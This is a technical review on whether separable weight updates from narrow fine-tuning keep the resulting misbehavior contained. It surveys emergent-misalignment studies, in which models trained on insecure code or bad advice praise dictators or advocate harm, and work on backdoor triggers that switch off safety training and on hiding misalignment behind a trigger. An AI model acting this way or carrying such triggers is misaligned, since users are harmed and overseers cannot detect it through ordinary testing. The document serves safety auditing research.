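# Weight-space separation and behavioral containment of narrowly fine-tuned misbehavior

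## Narrow fine-tuning and the difference between separate weights and contained behavior

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights, which a developer first sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to teach the model a particular skill, style or job. In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad behavior in a single field, such as insecure computer code, can make a model give harmful answers on subjects the examples don't cover. The change that such training makes to the weights may still be nearly perpendicular to the changes made by other training, and an engineer can add or subtract it in one operation. This separation in the weights does not mean that the bad behavior will stay in the field where the model learned it.

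### What fine-tuning adds to a model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the starting weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Some authors call the weight update ΔΦ a task vector. Training chooses ΔΦ to make the example answers as probable as possible, given their prompts. The training objective sums over only the fine-tuning examples, so it neither rewards nor penalizes changes to the answers on other prompts.

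A full update is as large as the model, 175 billion numbers in the case of GPT-3, and storing one for every task is expensive. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take one weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. For an incoming vector x the layer then computes

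h = W₀x + BAx,

with a constant scaling the second term. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a square matrix of side 5,120, a full update has about 26 million entries, a rank-32 adapter has 327,680, and a rank-1 adapter has 10,240.

In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row and B a single column. The layer multiplies A by the incoming vector to get one number, then adds the fixed direction B, scaled by that number, to its output. The adapter therefore changes the output for any input unless A's product with that input is close to zero, and BA has no check for whether the prompt is about medicine.

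As Hu and colleagues point out, an operator can add BA to the weights, later subtract it to recover W₀, and then add a different adapter. Subtraction works for every adapter, regardless of how the adapter affects the model while in place. So although this can make a fine-tune seem like a detachable part, it doesn't show that the fine-tune's effect on behavior is contained.

An adapter's output reaches the layers after it. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers connected by a residual stream, a running vector of activations for each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any depth as the embedding of the input (the vector that stands for each piece of text) plus everything the layers have written so far. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes each component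 as reading from and writing to its own subspaces of the stream through fixed linear maps. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that recurs throughout this research, the stream runs through 48 layers and is 5,120 numbers wide, and the model uses the same 5,120 numbers whether a question is about poetry or dosage.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) expresses the difference between a fine-tuned layer's output and the original's as ΔW·*a*, where ΔW is the weight update and *a* is the activation the layer receives. ΔW is the same for every prompt but *a* varies, so how widely fine-tuning changes the model's behavior depends on the inputs as much as on the weights.

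### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the central finding in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user makes an ordinary coding request and the assistant replies with vulnerable code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes flaws in the data such as openings for database attacks and overly permissive file settings, with no comment acknowledging them. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or advocated human eradication when asked questions unrelated to code. This is called broad, or emergent, misalignment. The narrow behavior that the data directly taught was only writing insecure code.

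As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of vulnerable code as teaching material that the user had asked for, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore did not explain the spread to other subjects. This control result has held up less well than the main effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does give misaligned answers when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) could not reproduce the contrast in sampled answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

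Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran a stronger control in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and paired them with correct or incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning also had this effect, which involved rewarding the model for its own bad answers instead of training it on bad answers written by someone else.

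The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in about 20% of samples on 8 selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions. The 8 questions are open-ended prompts, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" or an offer to grant the model one wish. The rate also varies between models. Drake and Eberstadt cite about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The misalignment is "broad" in the sense that it crosses subjects, but even within one fine-tuned model it does not appear everywhere. Nadaf tested a misaligned Qwen model on 83 groups of prompts and found misaligned answers in 58 of them, with rates per group ranging from zero to nearly half. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that some questions tend to draw better-aligned answers than others across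 several fine-tunes of the same model.

Nearly all these rates use the same scoring rule. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. On the alignment scale in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), 0 means harmful, dangerous or unethical and 100 means helpful, safe and ethical. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50 (some papers write "above 50"). Without the coherence threshold, a model damaged by training could look malicious, because the judge may give incoherent text a low alignment score.

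The rule leaves several choices open, and they move the numbers:

- **Denominator.** Betley and colleagues divide by the coherent answers only, Drake and Eberstadt by all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Coder-32B experiment, the same 400 samples gave 6.6% the first way and 4.8% the second.
- **Answers inside the training domain.** A model trained on risky financial advice will probably answer the "quick buck" question badly, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes such cases because they are the narrow behavior itself. In one of Nadaf's experiments this exclusion cut the rate from 33.7% to 22.6%.
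- **Baseline.** *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence standards in this field, applied the rule to models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, and 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned.

The baseline result is the most troubling of these because several published rates for open models trained on harmful data are no higher. A rate of 5% is hard to interpret without a matched control, meaning a model trained the same way on equivalent benign data. The match also has to be close. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that about 40 good examples cured it and prevented its return. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign the "cured" model again.

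Fine-tuning on insecure code has a weak effect in most open models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* claims that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the effect occurs only in the variants specialized for coding. That claim is too strong, since Drake and Eberstadt measured an effect of 3.4% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA. Still, researchers wanted something more reliable, and in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues released a set of model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to show a misbehavior so that others can study it. The three standard ones are LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their training answers are openly harmful, whereas the insecure code was not identified as insecure.

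The recipe takes little training. Nadaf reproduced it with one pass over 6,000 examples, in about 375 steps, using rank-32 adapters throughout the network. Turner and colleagues also got the effect from a single rank-1 adapter. On a short sample of Nadaf's, the three published model organisms gave misaligned answers at rates between 6.7% and 29.2%, while the original model gave none. Only the medical dataset came with matching good advice, so researchers who want a benign control for finance or sports must build it, as Rao and colleagues did for finance.

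### Three claims about a weight update

The claim that the medical organism's update is "separate" from the rest of the model's training could mean three things.

*Weight-space separation* is a claim about the geometry of weight updates. One way to test it is to treat two updates as vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them, where a value near zero means they are nearly orthogonal. This calculation uses only the updates, not the model's responses to prompts. Another way is to add and subtract the updates and check whether they interfere with each other.

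*Weight disentanglement* means that each update changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. A medical update, for example, would not change the model's answer to a question about poetry.

*Containment* is the narrower condition that the misbehavior does not appear outside a stated domain, under stated conditions. Fine-tuning may still change an answer about poetry, as long as the answer does not become harmful.

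If the original model behaved well, disentanglement implies containment, because answers outside the fine-tuning domain stay the same and so include no new misbehavior. But misbehavior can be contained without disentanglement. A medical fine-tune might shorten answers on every subject but give harmful ones only in medicine. The change in off-domain answers would be spillover, even though the misbehavior had not spread.

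Separation guarantees neither of the other two. Let two rank-1 updates to the same matrix be b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, where the a vectors determine which inputs each update responds to and the b vectors determine the direction of its output. Their inner product, (b₁·b₂)(a₁·a₂), is zero whenever b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, even if a₁ and a₂ are identical. Orthogonal updates can therefore respond to exactly the same prompts with exactly the same strength.

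Orthogonality may still help in practice. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), a training penalty that pushes updates towards orthogonality improved the performance of image classifiers with several updates combined by up to 4.17 points, although it slightly hurt some smaller models when only their MLP layers (the feed-forward part of each block) were trainable. Results were less encouraging for image generation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, compared a method that forces the outputs of merged adapters to be strictly orthogonal with a similar method that doesn't guarantee this. Human raters split 52.7% to 47.3% between the two methods' images and clearly preferred plain addition to both. Both papers test whether concepts combine cleanly in image models, which is relevant to whether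 separation leads to disentanglement. Neither measures misbehavior in a language model, so they provide no direct evidence about containment.

A claim that misbehavior is contained should also state the conditions under which it appears, because a domain can be defined by something other than a topic, such as a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger. Asking that model the usual questions without the trigger would not have revealed the misalignment.

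### Why anyone would reason from weights to behavior

The inference at issue is that if a harmful update is geometrically distinct, the harm stays in its domain. This has practical appeal because a behavioral test covers only the prompts that somebody thought to try, while the weights are finite and can be inspected without any prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025, and developers often keep their training data private. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the auditor as having only a base model and its fine-tune.

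Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can reveal a good deal about its behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and extracted the strongest directions of the difference by singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in which a matrix acts. They then watched for inputs whose activations lined up unusually well or badly with those directions. On models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off the safety training, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered cases, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A common method that uses only activations separated the triggered prompts when it had 313 of them, but failed when it had 10.

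Even here, the raw weight change is misleading on its own. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks the words in a model's vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune acts on them. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, because much of the pattern comes from the base model. The trigger became visible only after comparison with a group of clean fine-tunes.

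A method can be excellent at finding a backdoor that is present without being able to establish containment, which requires misbehavior to be absent on every off-domain prompt a user might type. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) comes closer to the evidence needed to infer containment from separate weights. It scores how far a fine-tuning update overlaps with the weight directions to which a model's safety behavior is most sensitive, and offers the score as a way to assess risk before any behavioral test. In full fine-tuning, the score distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones. But those directions were chosen for their effect on safety, and an update can overlap with them even if it is orthogonal to a coding fine-tune or to a dozen other fine-tunes.

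## What separable weight updates show and what they leave open

Two fine-tunes of one model are trained independently and usually change many of the same weights, yet adding their updates together often preserves both skills. This is the best reason to think of a fine-tune as a separate part of a model.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the weight update from fine-tuning on task t a task vector, τₜ = θₜ − θ₀. An engineer can multiply it by a coefficient λ and add it to any model with the same architecture. Adding it to θ₀ with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding several task vectors gives one model that can do several tasks, and subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task.

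In early experiments on eight image-classification tasks, merging two specialists (models fine-tuned on one task each) kept on average 98.9% of their accuracy, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, and the second depends on the model. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) merged eight tasks in three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They kept between 76.5% and 88.8% of specialist accuracy, with the largest version doing best.

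Subtracting task vectors also worked. In the largest CLIP model, it cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.4% to 18.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a broad image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.5%. If the weight change that produces bad medical advice behaved like these task vectors, subtracting it might remove the bad advice and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged.

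### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether this works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model's output is a linear function of the change, which would make the effects of two updates add. They applied the same task vectors to a linear approximation of each model. In the smallest setup, the accuracy of the eight-task merge dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the nonlinear part of the network was contributing.

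The condition they proposed instead is weight disentanglement. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. A model is disentangled with respect to its task vectors if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T),

where each gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the task sets. On a traffic sign, only the traffic-sign term is left. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, only g₀ is left, and this is the output of the original model.

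Real networks are disentangled to varying degrees. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pre-trained CLIP models are nearly disentangled when the coefficients are small, and that tasks interfere more once the coefficients exceed 1. Networks with random weights are not disentangled, so pre-training must create disentanglement.

A harmful medical update that was exactly disentangled, with D limited to medical questions, would therefore add no misbehavior outside medicine.

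### Larger models merge more easily

Image classifiers with a few hundred million weights differ greatly from language models, but the effect seems to get stronger with size. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 at sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They ran 384 experiments, merging between two and eight of the fine-tuned models. Larger merged models nearly always kept more of the performance of the models that went into them.

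The starting model's training mattered as much as its size. When Yadav and colleagues merged experts built on the plain 8-billion-parameter model, the merged model kept 0.66 of the specialists' performance with two experts and 0.39 with eight. When the experts were built on an instruction-tuned version, already trained to follow written requests, it kept 0.91 and 0.86. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning "further disentangles model weights".

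Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made the trend quantitative with 10,866 merged models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their nine experts covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. Averaged over possible choices of k experts for a model of size N, the loss follows

L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b).

L∞ is a floor on the loss that falls as the model grows, A sets how much adding experts can lower the loss, and b is a small constant. With all nine experts merged, the loss falls from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. The researchers conclude that larger models are easier to merge.

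A natural interpretation of these results is that learning is compartmentalized. A larger model has more capacity, so it can learn each new skill in a separate part of the network without affecting the others. If so, the effects of narrow harmful fine-tuning should also stay contained, and more reliably in the large instruction-tuned models that people deploy.

### What a successful merge leaves untested

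The scaling result is the weakest support for this reading. Wang, Gu and colleagues define "easier to merge" as having a lower loss at the same number of experts and needing fewer experts to get close to the floor. But a larger model has a lower loss even before any merging. A(N) isolates the benefit of adding experts, and they describe it as small and flat to decreasing with model size, so most of the improvement is in the floor.

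Their theory of the floor also points away from compartments. For many experts at equal weight, they derive

L∞ = L(θ₀) + c·gᵀμ + ½c²·μᵀHμ,

where μ is the average of the expert updates, g and H are the slope and curvature of the loss at the starting weights, and c is a fixed scale. Only the average update appears. Whatever distinguishes one expert from another goes into A, where it acts as noise that more averaging removes. A merge can therefore do well because the experts have something in common. These experts plausibly do, since one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions in their mathematics and science training data. The formula is only a leading-order approximation, but it explains successful merging without any separation of skills.

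Tests of disentanglement are more direct, but they cover only half of the definition. To measure the disentanglement error for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how often the merged model's prediction differs from the first specialist's on inputs from the first task, do the same for the second specialist and task, and add the two rates. They test no inputs from outside the two tasks, so an update could change the model's output on every other input and still have an error of zero. The measure also counts only changes in the predicted label, which suits image classification but has no obvious counterpart for an open-ended answer that turns hostile.

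Experiments on subtraction do include an outside task, ImageNet, and they find spillover there. The protocol looks for the strongest forgetting that keeps at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy, so it allows some damage. The fall from 75.5% to 72.5% used up most of that allowance. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* gives an even clearer case. With its orthogonality penalty, a merge of eight tasks in the largest CLIP model reached 100.08% of specialist accuracy, which the paper calls the functional realization of ideal weight disentanglement. Yet subtracting task vectors trained in the same way lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.44% to 75.39%, a small drop that still shows the updates affect images outside their own tasks.

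In language models, weight updates can have large effects outside their training tasks, and these effects can be beneficial. Yadav and colleagues also tested their merged models on four kinds of task that none of the experts had trained on, including resolving pronouns and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Exact disentanglement would have left the original model's scores unchanged, but the merged models usually did better than the original. At 64 billion parameters, the gain over plain PaLM-2 was about 30%. Part of this gain may come from practice at answering in the expected format, since plain PaLM-2 was weak on these tasks. Even so, the study that offers the best evidence for separation at scale also found that the updates changed behavior far outside their training tasks. The changes here were mostly improvements, but harmful changes could spread in the same way.

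A merge can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how the model stores its skills. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on the usual eight tasks but raised the learning rate tenfold for one of them. That task's update became five to seven times longer, and merged accuracy relative to the specialists fell by up to 14%. Label smoothing, a common training option that makes a model less confident, lowered it by up to 24%. They argue that the standard benchmarks are unusually favorable to merging because every specialist in them is trained with the same recipe. How well a merge works is therefore weak evidence of where a behavior will appear.

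### Orthogonal to what?

The other, geometric evidence for separation is that researchers often find nearly orthogonal weight updates from different fine-tunes. Basic calculus shows that near-orthogonality does not imply disentanglement.

For a small update τ, the change in the model's output on input x is approximately τᵀJ(x). Here J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, meaning the direction in weight space that changes this particular output fastest. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* uses this approximation to prove that task j leaves task t alone exactly when

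τⱼᵀJ(x) = 0 for every x in Dₜ.

The update has to be orthogonal to the gradients on the other task's inputs. The other task's update does not appear in the condition.

A model with two weights illustrates the difference. Suppose that task t has two inputs, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that one training step raises both outputs equally. The step is proportional to the sum of the gradients, so τₜ = (2, 0). Another update, τⱼ = (0, 1), is orthogonal to τₜ, yet it raises the output on the first input by 1 and lowers it on the second by 1. These effects cancel in the sum that produced τₜ, so the angle between the updates doesn't reflect them.

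The problem is worse for off-domain inputs. Poetry questions have gradients, but if nobody has fine-tuned the model on poetry, there is no poetry update to compare with. Showing that an update is orthogonal to coding and translation updates therefore doesn't establish how it affects poetry.

### The 2026 theorem and the direction in which it runs

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* connects orthogonality with disentanglement through a third property, called task-feature specialization. Each column of a weight matrix corresponds to an internal feature. A model is specialized for two tasks if the features that affect its output on one task's inputs don't affect its output on the other's.

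Specialization gives disentanglement because it makes each feature's contribution to τⱼᵀJ(x), and therefore the total, almost zero for inputs x from another task t. If task j does not use a feature, training on task j gives that feature almost no gradient, so its component of τⱼ is almost zero. If task j does use the feature, then by assumption task t does not, so its component of J(x) is almost zero.

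The theorem shows that specialization implies disentanglement and, separately, that columns of the weight matrix serving different tasks are orthogonal to each other. It does not show that orthogonality implies disentanglement. The paper states that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause of disentanglement" and treats it as a diagnostic clue.

In a pre-trained CLIP model, the researchers found that the angles between weight columns cluster sharply around 90°. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a model without any specialization could look much the same. The measurement also concerns angles within the original model's weights, whereas an auditor comparing two fine-tuning updates would measure the angle between those updates.

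The paper's second theorem does start from orthogonality. If training makes the columns within each update roughly orthogonal and limits their length, interference between tasks shrinks even when they share features. The proof assumes that the gradient on a typical input from task t points in nearly the same direction as τₜ, so that the angle between two updates can replace the angle between an update and a gradient. This replacement fails in the two-weight example, where both gradients are 45° away from τₜ. The assumption may be reasonable for a narrow classification task, but it doesn't cover inputs that belong to no task, and containment depends on whether those inputs use any task's specialized features. The paper discusses such inputs in a few sentences, supposing that ideally they would not use these features.

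Yoshida and colleagues' analysis of unequal updates is a useful check because it assumes the updates are orthogonal. If one of two orthogonal updates is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the longer one and 0.16 with the shorter. They attribute the merged model's loss of the weaker skill to this imbalance. But the sum still contains the shorter update in full. If the model has lost the skill, either the longer update is changing outputs on inputs for the shorter update's task, or the merge coefficient has shrunk the shorter update. The first would be interference between orthogonal updates.

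### How identical training can produce orthogonal adapters

LoRA adapters pose a further problem because the method itself makes cosines small. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) work out how small they are.

Recall that the adapter adds BA to a frozen weight matrix, and that training starts with B at zero and A at random values. Write G for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full matrix. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero as long as B is zero. So the first step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, changes only B, and the update becomes

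BA = −η·GAᵀA.

Suppose the layer takes d numbers as input and the adapter has rank r. Apart from a constant factor, AᵀA then acts almost like a projection P, which keeps the part of an input that lies along r random directions set by A and discards the rest. Full fine-tuning would move the weights along −G, whereas the adapter moves them along −GP, which keeps only the small part of G that lies along those r directions.

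Now train two adapters on the same data. They receive the same G, but they start from independent random matrices A and so have different projections P₁ and P₂. A random projection of this kind keeps on average a fraction r/d of any direction, which gives:

- The inner product of GP₁ and GP₂ is about (r/d)²‖G‖².
- The squared length of each is about (r/d)‖G‖².
- Their cosine is the first divided by the second, or about r/d.

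For a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs, r/d is 8/4096, or about 0.002, which corresponds to an angle of 89.9° between two adapters trained on the same data. Nadaf reproduced broad misalignment with rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for which r/d is about 0.006 on a layer with 5,120 inputs.

The two adapters can still do the same thing. Suppose the training data is a single example with activation x, so G = gxᵀ for some output direction g. On that example, the first adapter changes the layer's output by −η(xᵀP₁x)g and the second by −η(xᵀP₂x)g. Both changes are along g and, on average, the same size. The adapters differ only in the part of the input space they use to detect x, which was chosen at random before training. If both runs had used the same random A, the updates would have been identical, with a cosine of 1.

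The derivation holds only while A stays near its starting values, and real training with modern optimizers moves A. It also does not apply to full fine-tuning, which has no random A. Cosines can be much larger there, and in the paper on enforcing disentanglement, several pairs of ordinary CLIP fine-tunes had clearly correlated updates. For adapters, though, we should expect a cosine near zero even when two adapters have learned the same thing, so a low cosine alone can't show that they learned different things.

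### 150 adapters that share a behavior

Pulici and colleagues then tested what nearly orthogonal adapters have in common. They trained 150 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on only one Wikipedia article and eight questions and answers about it. The articles came in equal numbers from biology, computer science, economics, history, law and medicine.

The mean cosine across all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, and no pair exceeded 0.013. The r/d reference, averaged over the model's layers, is 0.0018, so the adapters were nearly four times as aligned as the derivation predicts for adapters with identical gradients. The researchers take this as a sign that the A matrices had moved toward input directions the adapters share. The updates were still orthogonal for practical purposes, and adapters for closely related articles were very nearly as orthogonal as those for unrelated ones.

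The researchers gave each adapter two tests. In the open-book test, the model answers questions with the article in the prompt, so it can do well just by reading carefully. In the cloze test, it fills in a blank in a sentence with a fact from the article, without seeing the article, so it needs the fact in its weights. They expressed each result as a share of the advantage that the article's own adapter has over the original model. The table covers collections of 16 or more articles.

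| What answers the questions | Share of open-book advantage | Share of cloze advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A random adapter trained on a different article | 82% | 2% |
| A merge of the collection's adapters | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on all the articles together | 99% | 94% |

An adapter trained on the wrong article provides most of the open-book benefit but essentially none of the article-specific knowledge. The adapters all learned to extract short answers from whatever text they were given. Adapters trained only on the questions, without any article, also learned to do this. They scored 0.773 on the open-book test, compared with 0.822 for the normal adapters and 0.504 for the original model, but did worse than the original model on the cloze test.

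This matters for containment because each adapter learned something narrow and something general from the same few examples, and the general part could not be seen in the cosines. The cloze test shows that merging the adapters lost most of what was specific to each article, and that the merged adapters scored almost as well as before on the open-book test mainly because of the behavior they all shared. The open-book test alone would have suggested that the adapters were independent modules.

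When the researchers ranked adapters by distance in weight space, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbors came from its own subject area, against 16% by chance. But when they picked the nearest adapter from a bank of 120 others for each of 30 held-out articles, its cloze score was only 0.435, compared with 0.415 for a random adapter and 0.507 for the article's own. With so few articles, the test could have missed a substantial benefit, so it shows only that a clear pattern in the weights need not come with an equally clear pattern in behavior.

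There are reasons for caution about the 82%. All the adapters trained on the same prompt template, but the original model was given that template without having trained on it. Part of the shared benefit may therefore be familiarity with the format. The cloze advantage is also small, at about 0.1, so the shares in the last column have wide margins. For example, the 95% interval for the random adapter runs from −19% to 17%. The experiment shows that orthogonal adapters can carry a common behavior to unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show how often they carry misbehavior, because the shared behavior was harmless.

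### Forcing updates to be orthogonal

Zhang and colleagues' raters saw little difference between images made with and without strict orthogonality, although imposing it should have helped if orthogonality separates concepts. The researchers took adapters for the image generator SDXL, each trained on one of 30 concepts, and merged them in pairs. To make each pair strictly orthogonal, they used a random mask at every layer to assign each output coordinate to at most one of the two adapters. The adapters' contributions therefore had an inner product of exactly zero on every input, which is a stronger guarantee than orthogonal weights provide.

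The comparison method used masks of the same density but allowed them to overlap, so the two methods differed only in orthogonality. Their images scored 0.93 on an automatic measure of content similarity, where 1 means identical. Plain addition has no protection against interference, but raters clearly preferred its images, which also scored better on all five quality measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interference between adapters is constructive.

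A side result from the same paper explains why orthogonality does so little. Deleting a random 90% of a single adapter's output coordinates and rescaling the rest lowered the quality of the generated images, but they still showed the intended character or style. One could therefore split an adapter's output into ten non-overlapping parts, each orthogonal to the others, and any one of them would still carry the concept. Orthogonal parts of these image adapters can hold the same content because it is stored redundantly, though the redundancy may differ in language adapters.

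### When updates overlap

Updates can also have a lot in common without sharing a misbehavior. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction-following task. They stacked the corresponding matrices from all the adapters and found that 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation in every layer. Adapters rebuilt from these shared directions alone still worked well, including on tasks left out of the analysis, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

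About 500 image classifiers also shared a small set of directions, as the adapters did. The researchers took these classifiers unfiltered from a public repository, and they covered medical scans, satellite photographs and other subjects. When the researchers rebuilt five further classifiers from 16 shared directions, average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. They found similar structure in 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B and 177 of GPT-2. They state that their theory does not prove the hypothesis, which rests on these measurements, and they do not explain why the shared directions arise. Some of the overlap among adapters could be trivial, because adapters trained from the same random A matrix would share input directions from the start.

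This is consistent with the near-orthogonality of the document adapters because the two findings rest on different measures. Kaushik and colleagues compare the directions that make up the rows and columns of the matrices, while a cosine compares whole matrices. For example, two rank-1 updates, ba₁ᵀ and ba₂ᵀ, with a₁ perpendicular to a₂, write to the same output direction but have a cosine of zero. The document adapters show a milder form of this pattern. The subspaces of their output directions overlapped about three times as much as random ones would (0.155 against 0.051), while the mean cosine between whole updates stayed below 0.01.

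So if two harmful adapters share directions, the shared part may only be what fine-tuning does to that model, such as adapting it to short answers or a chat format. The same doubt applies to any proposed "safety subspace". Resolving it requires measuring how much each harmful adapter overlaps with benign adapters of the same rank, trained for as long on data in the same format, and checking whether the harmful pair shares anything beyond that. Without this comparison, it is hard to judge even whether an overlap is large. Between two rank-8 adapters on a layer with 4,096 inputs, a cosine of 0.1 looks nearly orthogonal, but it is about fifty times the value that the r/d derivation gives for two adapters trained on the same data.

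## How a small weight change alters behavior on unrelated inputs

The gradient J(x) determines how far an update τ moves the output on an input x, but neither the length of τ nor its angle to another update takes J(x) into account. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues include J(x) in their analysis and prove that if the weight directions that fit the training examples also move the outputs on other inputs, gradient descent must change those other outputs, even when the update is short.

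### The spillover theorem

Suppose the model outputs a single number. With several outputs, J(x) becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output, and the argument stays the same. Fine-tuning uses m examples, far fewer than the model has weights. Let r be the list of gaps between the desired and current outputs on these examples, so that ‖r‖² is the squared size of the local edit.

The theorem needs four definitions:

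- The *fine-tuning tangent space* T is the set of all weighted sums of J(x₁), …, J(xₘ), the gradients on the training inputs at the starting weights.
- The *spillover loss* is half the average squared change in the output, ½E[(f(x; θ₀ + τ) − f(x; θ₀))²]. The average runs over an evaluation distribution, which can be any population of inputs, such as questions the developer did not mean to affect.
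- The *population tangent kernel* is the matrix K = E[J(x)J(x)ᵀ], averaged over the same inputs. For a small weight change v, vᵀKv is the average squared change in their outputs.
- The *tangent-space overlap* γ comes from the direction in T that disturbs the evaluation inputs least: γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv/‖v‖² for any nonzero v in T. If γ is above zero, every direction that can help fit the examples also moves the evaluation outputs.

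The proof is short when the output is exactly linear in the weights, so that f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)ᵀτ. Suppose the training gradients are linearly independent, so an exact fit exists. Let J_S be the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and let σ be the largest factor by which J_S can stretch a vector.

1. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds a multiple of J_Sᵀ times the remaining gaps. This is a weighted sum of the training gradients, so τ stays in T.
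2. Training converges when J_Sτ = r. Since ‖J_Sτ‖ is at most σ‖τ‖, the update must have length at least ‖r‖/σ.
3. The spillover loss equals ½E[(J(x)ᵀτ)²], which is ½τᵀKτ.
4. Because τ lies in T, τᵀKτ is at least γ²‖τ‖².

Together these give

spillover loss ≥ ½γ²‖τ‖² ≥ ½γ²‖r‖²/σ².

Awasthi and colleagues drop the ½ in their linear calculation, which affects only the constant. The bound grows with the squares of the overlap and the edit. Keeping the update small does not help because, by step 2, an update shorter than ‖r‖/σ cannot fit the examples, and one long enough to fit them causes spillover whenever γ is above zero.

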